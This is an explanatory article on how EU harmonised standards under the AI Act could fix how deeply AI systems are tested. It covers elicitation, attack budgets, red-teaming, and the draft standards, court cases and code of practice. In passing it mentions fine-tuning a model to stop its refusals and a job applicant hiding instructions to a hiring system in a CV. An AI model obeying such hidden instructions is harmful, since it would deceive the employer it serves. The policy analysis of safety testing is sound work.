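# Harmonised Standards and the Depth of AI Testing under EU Law

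## What a harmonised standard does and what testing depth means

A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. The law sets out in broad terms what a product must achieve, and the standard provides the measurements, procedures and paperwork a manufacturer can use to show that a product does so. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows it is legally presumed to have met the requirements it covers.

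The EU has legislated for products in this way since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a commentary on a 2016 court case, explains that directives regulate only the essential requirements of general interest, while private organisations made up of experts and business representatives define the technical detail.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and follows the same pattern. Its main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers build into many different products. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk systems. The result of a test on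 an AI model depends heavily on how much effort the tester makes, so a standard that specifies only the test method leaves the amount of effort to whoever runs the test.

### From request to citation

*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), an online explainer updated in 2025, divides the route to a harmonised standard into six steps. An older standard, EN 13242:2002, is a useful example of these steps because a court case put its history on the public record. It covers the aggregates, such as crushed stone, that builders lay under floors and roads.

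The Commission begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision that names the parts of the law in need of standards and sets a delivery date. It consults the standards bodies and other interested parties on a draft, and representatives of the member states have to approve the result. The standards bodies may refuse the request, but they usually accept, even when they doubt that they can meet the date. For EN 13242, the Commission issued its request (then called a "mandate") in July 1998. For the AI Act, it did so in May 2023, well before the legislators had finished the Act, and asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), notes that the request excludes the Act's obligations for general-purpose models. This exclusion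 matters a good deal for the testing of frontier models.

Experts from the national standards bodies then draft the standard in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules stop them from revealing working drafts. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers but do not write the text, according to the European Commission's FAQ on AI standards. A draft moves to the next stage once the experts reach consensus.

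The choice of verb in a draft has legal consequences. By convention, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). So if a clause said testers "should" make repeated attempts, a tester who made only one would still conform. The JRC adds that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity.

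The third step is the enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments on the complete draft and vote on it. Comments from different countries often conflict. The drafters can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" vote from that country later, or drop the disputed material. Pouget and colleagues note that if material is dropped, the remaining text may no longer cover everything in the Commission's request. A required number of testing hours or attempts seems a likely candidate for removal because it would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, though this is a guess about how a committee would behave.

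The national bodies then vote formally on the draft, which can go back for another round if they reject it. Only minor edits are allowed after approval. CEN and CENELEC publish the approved standard and typically sell it. CEN approved EN 13242, for example, in September 2002.

At this point the standard has no special legal effect. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and corresponds to the law. If it does, the Commission adopts an implementing act and publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. This publication is called the citation, and the presumption starts with it. The reference to EN 13242 appeared in March 2003, nearly five years after the mandate.

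Accounts differ on who checks the AI standards. Bisconti and Galisai describe independent consultants, appointed by the Commission, who examine how a draft maps onto the law. Pouget and colleagues write that the Commission decided to assess the AI Act standards itself, which better fits the Commission's own description of a substantive review after publication. If so, the same institution orders the standards, oversees the drafting and judges the result. This process may also change, since *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that the EU has scheduled a revision of the underlying Standardisation Regulation for 2026 to make the system faster and more flexible.

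### Article 40(1) and the words "to the extent"

Under Article 40(1) of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models that conform to harmonised standards, or to parts of them, are presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover" them. The presumption applies only once the Commission has published the standards' references in the Official Journal.

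The text on the European Commission's *Article 41* page repeats the limit in nearly the same words. The article allows the Commission to lay down "common specifications" when standards are late or missing. These also create a presumption of conformity, but only to the extent that they cover the requirement. A code of practice, the other instrument the Commission has promoted for general-purpose models, does not create this presumption.

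Both articles mention general-purpose models, so the Act would allow a harmonised standard, with full legal effect, on how to evaluate the most capable ones. But the Commission's request does not cover general-purpose models.

The words "to the extent" limit the presumption to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider who follows a cited standard on robustness gains no presumption of conformity on data quality. Each cited standard has an annex (usually "Annex Z") that shows these limits by mapping the standard's clauses to articles of the law. The annex to EN 13242 listed the clauses that met the Commission's mandate and limited the presumption to the intended uses it named. Bisconti and Galisai want the same clause-by-clause mapping for the AI standards, and they warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

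An annex of this kind is much clearer about which of the Act's requirements a standard covers than about how deeply a provider must test. Suppose a cited standard contains the clause "the provider shall test the system against adversarial inputs", and the annex maps that clause to the Act's article on robustness. A provider tries one adversarial input, sees the system resist it, and files the report. The mapping leaves unclear whether the provider has earned the presumption.

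The provider's lawyer would argue that the annex lists the clause against the article, the clause requires a test, and the provider ran one. The authority's lawyer would reply that the standard covers whether a test exists but not how thorough it is, so the Act itself governs thoroughness. Article 8(1) of the Act requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This phrase ties the duty to the best established methods without naming them, and one attempt would hardly meet it. The authority's reading seems closer to the words "to the extent", but it deprives the provider of much of the certainty that the standard was supposed to give. Stating a number of attempts in the standard would remove the dispute, but whoever chose the number would be deciding how much testing is enough.

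### What the presumption does and does not do

The presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. A provider that uses its own method has to defend every part of it. If the provider relies on a cited standard, public authorities must disprove conformity. They can do so by showing that the provider did not really follow the standard, or that the product still falls short of the law. The provider has a duty to comply with the law in either case.

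Using the standard is voluntary. Pouget and colleagues point out that a provider may ignore the standards and work from the legal text with the help of handbooks or legal opinions. The provider may get an answer sooner this way, or one better suited to its product, but it does not get the presumption of conformity.

Authorities can still act against a conforming system under the ordinary procedure in Article 79, which the European Commission's *Article 79* page summarises. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, evaluates an AI system that presents a risk. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it demands corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall. If the operator does too little, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system.

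Article 82, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk* page, covers a high-risk system that complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must then require the operator to take all appropriate measures. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority sets a deadline, the provider must fix every affected system on the market, and the Commission afterwards decides whether the national measures were justified.

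Article 82 partly remedies shallow AI testing. A provider might run every test in a cited standard, and an authority might later spend ten times the effort and find dangerous behaviour. The authority can then act even if the provider met every legal requirement. But it has to find the staff and money for the deeper test, and by then the system is probably in use.

The leading case on the legal status of harmonised standards is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), which concerned crushed stone. A builder had built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on hardcore supplied by Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. An Irish court traced the damage to pyrite, a sulphur-bearing mineral, in the stone. Tests on samples from the building showed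 that the stone failed the standard EN 13242, in particular on sulphur content. The supplier's appeal raised the question of whether only the test method named in the standard, applied at the time of production or supply, could prove that failure.

The Court first held that a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so EU judges can interpret it. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard's legal effects depend on the Commission publishing its reference. The standard did not help the stone's supplier in the contract dispute, because its sulphur test did not bind the Irish court on the method or timing of proof, and the court did not have to presume that the stone was fit for its purpose. The directive behind the standard aimed to remove obstacles to trade, so the presumption of fitness served only to let the product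 circulate freely in the EU.

Within that field, though, the presumption is strong. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated in the same judgment that member states may not impose additional requirements on products that already satisfy the standard. If that reasoning carries over to AI, a national authority could not simply demand five hundred attempts where a cited standard requires fifty. The analogy is imperfect because the case arose under a construction directive that the EU has since repealed, and which had a narrower aim than the AI Act, whose aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

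The fact that this legal effect is limited to market access also suggests that conformity alone will not protect a provider from claims for damages. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which extends to software, supports this. Under the Directive, a court deciding whether a product was defective treats the relevant safety requirements as one of several circumstances, along with others such as foreseeable use.

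If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them, but for a long time most had to pay to do so. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* (case C-588/21 P) for two non-profit organisations that had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court went further in April 2026, in a case about international standards that an EU directive on tobacco products refers to. Its press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), states that access must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU has to bear the cost. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling but read it narrowly, stressing that the Court had again declined to rule on copyright, which in their view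 leaves the protection of their texts intact.

The 2026 judgment also holds that a campaign group with access to the prescribed measurement method cannot rely on a different one to get products off the market. In the Irish case, the judge was free to use other evidence. The cases differ in that the tobacco dispute was about emission limits for which the directive itself prescribed the method, while the Irish builder sued over a contract. An outside researcher who thinks an official AI test is too shallow would want to know which of the two situations applies.

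### Elicitation and testing depth

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out what a model can do. They may reword prompts, give the model tools, let it try repeatedly or train it further. The same model can fail or succeed at a task depending on how it is elicited. In an invented example, one tester gives a language model a small program with a hidden security flaw and asks it in a single prompt to find the flaw and demonstrate it. The model answers wrongly, and the tester records a failure. A second tester lets the same, unchanged model run the program, read the error messages and keep notes, and allows it fifty attempts. The model succeeds on the thirty-first.

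Both results are accurate. The first describes roughly what a casual user would get, and the second what a persistent user with some software skills would get, which is what a regulator worried about misuse needs to know.

Tools and repetition together can raise the chance of success far more than either does alone. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the bare prompt works once in a thousand tries, fifty attempts give about a 5% chance of success. If tools raise the success rate to 4% per attempt, one attempt still fails 96% of the time, but fifty attempts give about an 87% chance of success. The formula overstates what repetition achieves because real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a task tends to misread it again. Repetition also helps only if someone can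 recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a working exploit and harder for a plan.

The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from failed attempts. After fifty failures in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 6% per attempt. Even if the true rate were 0.6%, an attacker with a thousand attempts would almost certainly succeed.

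Testing depth is the amount of elicitation effort that testers apply before anyone accepts a test's result. An attack budget is a stated maximum or minimum for that effort. Six quantities make up most of an attack budget.

| Quantity | What the tester varies | How a clause could state it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the model may try each task | A minimum number per task |
| Computing | How much processing the model uses, for instance to reason at length before it answers | A cost or a volume of computation per task |
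| Expert hours | How long skilled people spend on prompts and on the study of failures | Hours, with a level of skill |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of the finished model on a small set of examples, for instance to stop it from refusing | A number of examples or training runs |
| Scaffolding | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act | A list of tools, or a named reference program |
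| Access to the model | Whether testers see only the public product, or also a version without safeguards, or the model's internal parameters | A named level of access |

The items in the table are less alike than they look. Anyone can count attempts from a log. Expert hours can also be counted, but an hour from a leading specialist differs greatly from an hour from a newcomer. Two scaffolds with identical lists of tools can also perform quite differently. Much of the rest depends on access, because a tester who can reach only the public product may be unable to fine-tune the model.

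Could a cited standard fix these quantities, and should it?

The legal form offers some support for standards that specify testing effort. Article 40(1) does not distinguish clauses on testing effort from other clauses. European standards have also long prescribed how to test as well as what to achieve. For example, EN 13242 specified its sulphur test by referring to a separate standard on chemical methods, and the Commission's mandate had told CEN that it should in general refer to only one method for each characteristic.

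People who know the AI standards well are more doubtful. Pouget and colleagues contrast AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million and leave the measurement to a laboratory. They think the AI committees are unlikely to set comparable limits, because the field is too varied and has no long experience to draw on. The JRC asks for standards that are precise enough to verify, but accepts that they may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general standard cannot contain performance thresholds that make sense in every sector, since an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They add that adversarial testing poses a specific difficulty, because independent laboratories must be able to run the test with similar outcomes, while the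 test must also leave room for new attack techniques.

Most of these doubts are about how good a result must be to pass. Testing depth is a separate question of how thoroughly someone must test before reporting a result. A committee that could never agree on one acceptable failure rate for both hospitals and chatbots might still agree that a single prompt is not enough to report that "the model cannot do this". Bisconti and Galisai themselves suggest that standards could require laboratories to report how much results vary between runs, and could require adversarial tests by people organisationally independent of the developers. Neither requirement would set a testing budget, but requiring a certain number of runs would not be a large step from there.

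The second half of the question is harder, mostly because of incentives. If the standard sets no minimum number of attempts, each developer decides how much to test, and one that wants to report a harmless model has a reason to stop early. A minimum of, say, fifty gives that developer a reason to stop at fifty, because further attempts earn no additional presumption of conformity and might reveal something that calls for expensive safeguards. The committee would therefore have to set the minimum assuming that many developers will treat it as a maximum. It would also have to do so well in advance if EN 13242, which took five years from mandate to citation, is any guide.

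## The standards being written for high-risk AI systems

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act took legal effect on 14 October 2026, nearly three years and five months after the Commission requested a set of such standards. It covers how a company organises its quality management. The standards that deal directly with testing were still drafts, and their publicly available parts set no minimum number of attempts or hours. The drafts mostly have providers of AI systems set their own criteria, plan tests accordingly and document both.

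### From the first request to the first citation

| Date | Event | Months since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for AI standards | 0 |
| April 2025 | The deadline in the request passes without a finished standard | 23 |
| June 2025 | The Commission replaces the request with a new one | 25 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC decide to speed up the drafting | 29 |
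| May 2026 | Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging go to enquiry | 36 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286, on quality management | 38 |
| 27 July 2026 | The law that postpones the high-risk duties enters into force | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect | 41 |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring | 54 |
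| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 62 |

JTC 21 was set up in June 2021, almost two years before the first request. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The European Commission later reported that the officials had found problems with the standards' structure and scope, how they fitted together, and the "level of granularity of technical requirements". The Commission did not say whether the requirements were too coarse or too fine, but too coarse seems more likely, since its research centre had been asking for standards precise enough to verify.

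The June 2025 request, C(2025) 3871, repealed the first one and was based on the final Act. The European Commission had already listed a revision in its 2024 work programme for standardisation, so the missed deadline was not the only reason for the new request.

Four months later the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would see each text for information and final comments before it went to enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

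The rule about comments could matter a good deal for testing depth. Suppose a national body answers the enquiry on the cybersecurity draft by proposing a minimum number of attack attempts. If the draft wins enough support anyway and goes straight to publication, the proposal has to wait for the second edition, and the Commission may cite the first edition in the meantime. Whoever wrote the enquiry text then has more influence over the amount of testing than the usual procedure would give them. (The announcement does not name the six drafts, so the cybersecurity standard may or may not be among them.)

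The standards bodies had good reason to hurry, because most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 and providers would have faced them without any cited standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers JTC 21 for outsiders, reported in December 2025 that the Commission had proposed a package to simplify its digital rules. For AI, this led to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* page.

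Even with the postponement, the standards may be ready only shortly before the duties apply. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, was due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025 but went on 28 May 2026. Its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At the same pace, the logging standard would start giving a presumption of conformity around the end of August 2027, three months before the first duties apply. If the testing drafts keep to a similar schedule, any that needs a second round will probably not be ready when those duties begin.

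Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, records the adoption of EN 18286 on 12 July 2026 and its citation through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox reports in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers who apply EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act. The Commission can cite a standard with restrictions, which exclude named parts of it from this presumption. Arthur Cox mentions no restriction, but its one-paragraph summary could easily omit one.

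Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system and to set out, among other things, its test procedures and how often it will carry them out. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation, and claims that the standard "changes everything". The consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, welcomes practical processes that others can verify in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

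EN 18286 probably has little effect on testing depth. A provider whose written procedure calls for one attempt per task, once before release, has specified both a procedure and a frequency. Whether one attempt is enough depends on Articles 9 and 15, and the Commission had cited no standard for either article when EN 18286 took effect.

### How Articles 9 and 15 bear on testing depth

Article 9 requires the provider to estimate the risks of its system in its intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), draft prEN 18228, repeats the definition and adds that the behaviour of all types of relevant users counts and that misuse can be intentional.

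A recruiter might ask a system that ranks job applicants to exclude older people, then reword the request twice when the system refuses. Hardly anyone would call this unforeseeable, so a test that ends with the first refusal does not cover the misuse that Article 9 describes. The article therefore implies more than one attempt, though it gives no number. It also implies a limit, because few recruiters would hire a team of specialists for three months to get round the refusal, and a provider could fairly argue that it need not foresee this.

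The draft's definition of "state of the art" further limits how much testing providers must do. According to a note, the phrase covers what people currently and generally accept as good practice, and does not necessarily include experimental research. If someone published a new way of prompting that doubled the success rate of attacks, attackers could use it the same day, but a provider could maintain for some time that the law does not yet require it to test with that method.

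Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand. This is the closest the Act comes to setting a number of attempts, because a threshold for a failure rate implies a minimum sample size. If the provider of the ranking system decides that manipulation may succeed in at most 1% of attempts, and wants to show this with 95% confidence, it needs about 300 attempts with no successes (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). For a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000.

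So a standard could determine the number of test attempts without specifying it, by fixing the level of confidence and requiring the provider to state its threshold. But the provider would still choose the threshold, and a generous one would require fewer attempts. The calculation also treats all attempts as equal, so three hundred variants of the same clumsy prompt would satisfy it but reveal very little about what a capable attacker could do.

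Article 15 contains separate duties on robustness and cybersecurity, which call for different kinds of depth in testing. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise in ordinary operation. A tester can sample the conditions of use, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. Cybersecurity concerns attackers who exploit the system's weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. They keep searching until they find the worst possible input, so an average over typical inputs is of little use. The tester has to assume an attacker with a certain amount of time, skill and knowledge, and search about as hard. Article 15 does not describe this attacker, but requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

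The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 applies to attempts by unauthorised third parties, such as an applicant who hides instructions to the system in a CV. The recruiter in the example is an authorised user, so the repeated rewording falls under foreseeable misuse in Article 9. Both are trying to make the same model do something it should not, but different standards will cover them, and the wording of the two articles does not require the tests to be equally deep.

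### What the drafts contain on testing

Working drafts are confidential, according to ETUC, but people can buy a draft once it goes to enquiry. The free previews of the risk management and cybersecurity drafts contain the table of contents, the scope and many definitions, but stop well before the clauses on testing. The public material therefore does not show whether those clauses contain a figure, though the contents pages and the scope allow some inferences.

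The risk management draft is the more explicit of the two. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The sentence is nearly identical to one in EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, from which JTC 21 also borrowed terms. The approach works reasonably well for medical devices, partly because standards for particular kinds of device supply many of the limits. The AI draft likewise notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods, but AI has few product standards of this kind so far.

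The testing clause in CEN-CENELEC's draft takes up a little over three of about seventy pages, compared with fifteen for the definitions. Its headings cover a test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. The draft defines a test plan as a description of the objectives of the tests and "the means and schedule for achieving them". The provider keeps the plan in the risk management file. The means would presumably include the number of attempts and the tools that testers give the model. An inspector could then compare the plan with the tests that the provider ran. This would help catch a provider that cut its tests short, but would be less useful if the provider had planned a short test from the start.

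It is harder to identify which standard covers accuracy and robustness. Older descriptions of the programme put them in Part 2 of prEN 18229, a series on trustworthiness that JTC 21 has since rearranged. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet published in Luxembourg in July 2026, lists Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight. The committee's own risk management draft of May 2026 seems out of date on this point, since it still refers to Part 1 as "Logging, transparency and human oversight". The data sheet covers only the major projects, but it lists no general draft on accuracy and robustness. The nearest entry is prEN 18281, on evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems.

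A testing standard could copy a mechanism from the logging draft, which does not itself deal with testing. The draft requires the provider to answer a table of questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep its logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. The strictness of the duty therefore depends on features of the risk, which the provider has to establish, and there is no single retention period for all AI systems. A testing standard could use a similar table to require more attack attempts where harm is irreversible.

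CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, comes closest to addressing attack budgets. It supports Article 15(5) and is intended to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure is adequate. Its clause on verification and testing has headings on resistance to poisoned training data, adversarial testing, extraction of confidential information, red-team testing (in which testers act as attackers), the events in a system's life that trigger a test, and acceptance criteria.

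The most interesting heading in the draft is "Attacker knowledge assumptions". The draft evidently requires someone to state whether a test assumes an attacker who knows the model's internal parameters or one who sees only its answers, because the first can do far more. Security certification, an older field, also scores an attacker's time, skill and equipment, which no heading in the draft mentions.

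The page numbers suggest that the testing clause is short on detail. The parts on choosing relevant attacks, designing and running the test, attacker knowledge, and confidentiality all begin on page 38. The acceptance criteria share page 39 with red-team testing and the start of the next clause. That leaves room to state a single number, but not a graded scale of attack budgets for different kinds of system. The draft also has no normative references, meaning other documents that users of the standard must follow. Any detailed test method would therefore have to be in those few pages, and not in a separate standard like the one that specifies the sulphur test for crushed stone.

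The introduction to CEN-CENELEC's draft notes that AI security techniques are still developing. Where a specific technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can apply alternative measures and justify them in its technical documentation. This is sensible for a small company that builds its product on another firm's model and cannot fine-tune it. But if the principle extends to test techniques as well as protective measures, a provider could replace a required number of test attempts with a written explanation.

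On the public evidence, the risk management draft relies on criteria that the provider sets and justifies, while the cybersecurity draft relies on a procedure with some criteria of its own. Neither preview contains a number. Both drafts address whether a particular product is safe in its intended setting and withstands misuse and attack. The Commission did not ask JTC 21 to address the separate question of how much a general model could do if someone were determined to draw out its capabilities.

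### Who sets the level

If the final texts match the previews, the provider will first decide how deeply to test its system, and any challenge from authorities will come afterwards. JTC 21 decides how much freedom the standard gives providers, and the Commission then decides whether to cite a standard that allows that much.

The European Commission has confirmed that its AI Office will assess the AI standards itself, with support from the JRC, using a checklist originally agreed with CEN and CENELEC for outside consultants. Stating a number of test attempts would help a standard meet the criteria that it leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and that its tests be reproducible and objectively verifiable. But the checklist also says a standard should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and an opponent could object that setting a number means interpreting the Act's word "appropriate".

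Another criterion on the checklist is that requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. If the Commission applied this strictly, a standard could not require a minimum number of expert hours or a certain level of skill in the testers, which are two of the things that most affect what a test finds. In practice the criterion must be somewhat flexible, because the Commission has cited a standard on quality management, which is largely about how a company is organised (a matter Article 17 regulates), and the risk management draft has a section headed "Competence of personnel". Still, a requirement for a minimum number of attempts would pass the checklist more easily than a requirement for skilled testers, although skilled testers may well find more.

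The European Commission holds no statistics on who sits on the committee, and the members' list on the committee's online platform gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The committee's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts.

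That figure deserves some caution because the Commission gave no response rate, and "independents" could include consultants whose clients are technology companies. A head count also doesn't measure influence. An engineer whose employer pays for the work can attend every drafting call, while a volunteer from a small charity can attend only some of them.

EU law gives four organisations a formal role in representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. All four follow JTC 21, but some are much more active than others. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. ETUC, which represents workers, leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work. EU funding covers much of their cost, but the sums are modest. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and ETUC €366,000, for standards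 of all kinds, not only AI.

Small Business Standards, the fourth organisation, chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Its members would find a fixed amount of testing expensive. A chair is supposed to steer the discussion, not decide it, so this role doesn't show that the organisation influenced the text. But it does make it less clear that a few large companies run the committee. The biggest developers might even welcome a high minimum amount of testing, since they can afford deep tests that their smaller competitors cannot.

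Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, says that large companies dominate the committee. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in the EU institutions. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 with a letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted a better balance of interests, modelled on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

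In her letter, the European Ombudsman observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems, as well as technical ones. Setting the amount of testing involves both, because statistics can determine how many attempts a test needs to reach a given confidence, but not how much remaining risk the public should bear. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce and how they produce it, which the Ombudsman found difficult to reconcile with recent case law, above all the Irish judgment on crushed stone.

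In its answer of 12 February 2026, the Commission conceded that it must monitor the process in detail and check the final drafts against the law. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. But it maintained that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the legal requirements. If it finds a testing clause too weak, it can therefore refuse to cite the standard, but it cannot add a number to the clause. It could write its own common specifications under Article 41. It had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

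It defends the committee partly on grounds of expertise. Turning legal duties into specifications requires people who know the technology, and most of them work in industry, as do the main users of the standards. The conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a strong point about testing depth, because the people who know how much effort it takes to break a model's safeguards are often those who built them.

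On openness, the European Commission argued that a draft is not part of EU law until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the court rulings on free access do not yet apply to it. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It pointed to other safeguards, saying that anyone can comment during the public enquiry and that member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after citation. In an annex to the reply, CEN and CENELEC stressed that they had done more than is customary to inform the public, mentioning a website and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

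The enquiry gives outsiders a text to comment on but not the reasons behind it. Suppose a working group considered requiring at least fifty attempts and then dropped the idea. It may have found that the number meant nothing across such different systems, or a few companies may have objected to the cost. The published draft would look the same in either case. The minutes could show the reason, but the public cannot read them, and the code of conduct forbids experts to reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people work for. This rule has some merit, because an engineer may be more willing to admit how quickly a safeguard failed if the remark stays private. Keeping affiliations secret is harder to defend on that ground, since a published list of members and employers would not reveal what anyone said.

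On 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and what it had done to make the process inclusive. The question of transparency remained unresolved. She noted that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission has legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open.

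On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests do not bind the Commission. By that date, the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity had been out for six months. Unless the Commission also gets past minutes released, any new openness will come too late to show how the working groups arrived at their testing clauses, and will mostly help people who want to follow the second editions.

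## Elicitation duties in the code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's draft standards cover products such as a system that ranks job applicants. Article 55 of the AI Act places a separate testing duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet it. The code covers elicitation in more detail than any public part of the draft standards. Under the code, providers should use elicitation methods at the forefront of research and have at least as much skill as likely misusers. The code gives few numbers, though, and a provider that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

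### Article 55 and the legal effect of the code

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and whose harm could spread widely through the products built on them. Article 55(1)(a) requires providers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

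It is hard to keep a protocol both standardised and state of the art. A protocol becomes standardised once many people agree on it and stop changing it, but the state of the art in elicitation advances whenever someone finds a better prompt or scaffold. The duty to use such protocols has also applied since August 2025 without any harmonised standard on elicitation. Until one exists, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that their own method is adequate.

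Independent experts whom the Commission had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter on safety and security, one of three in the code. They worked on it for nine months, with comments from providers, civil society and other experts, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks.)

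In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The law firm UGGC Avocats, in *AI Act* (2025), nevertheless expects signatories to benefit from a "presumption of compliance". That seems to overstate the code's effect, because under the Act a code is only a means of demonstrating compliance.

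Suppose two providers each allow their model twelve attempts per task. One follows a hypothetical cited standard that requires twelve. If the Commission thinks this is too few, it has to show that the provider misapplied the standard, that the standard does not cover the point, or that the standard falls short of the law. The other provider follows the code and argues that twelve attempts are state of the art. The Commission can answer that leading developers now use fifty, and the provider then has to defend its number. The Commission does not need to challenge the code, because the code requires the state of the art.

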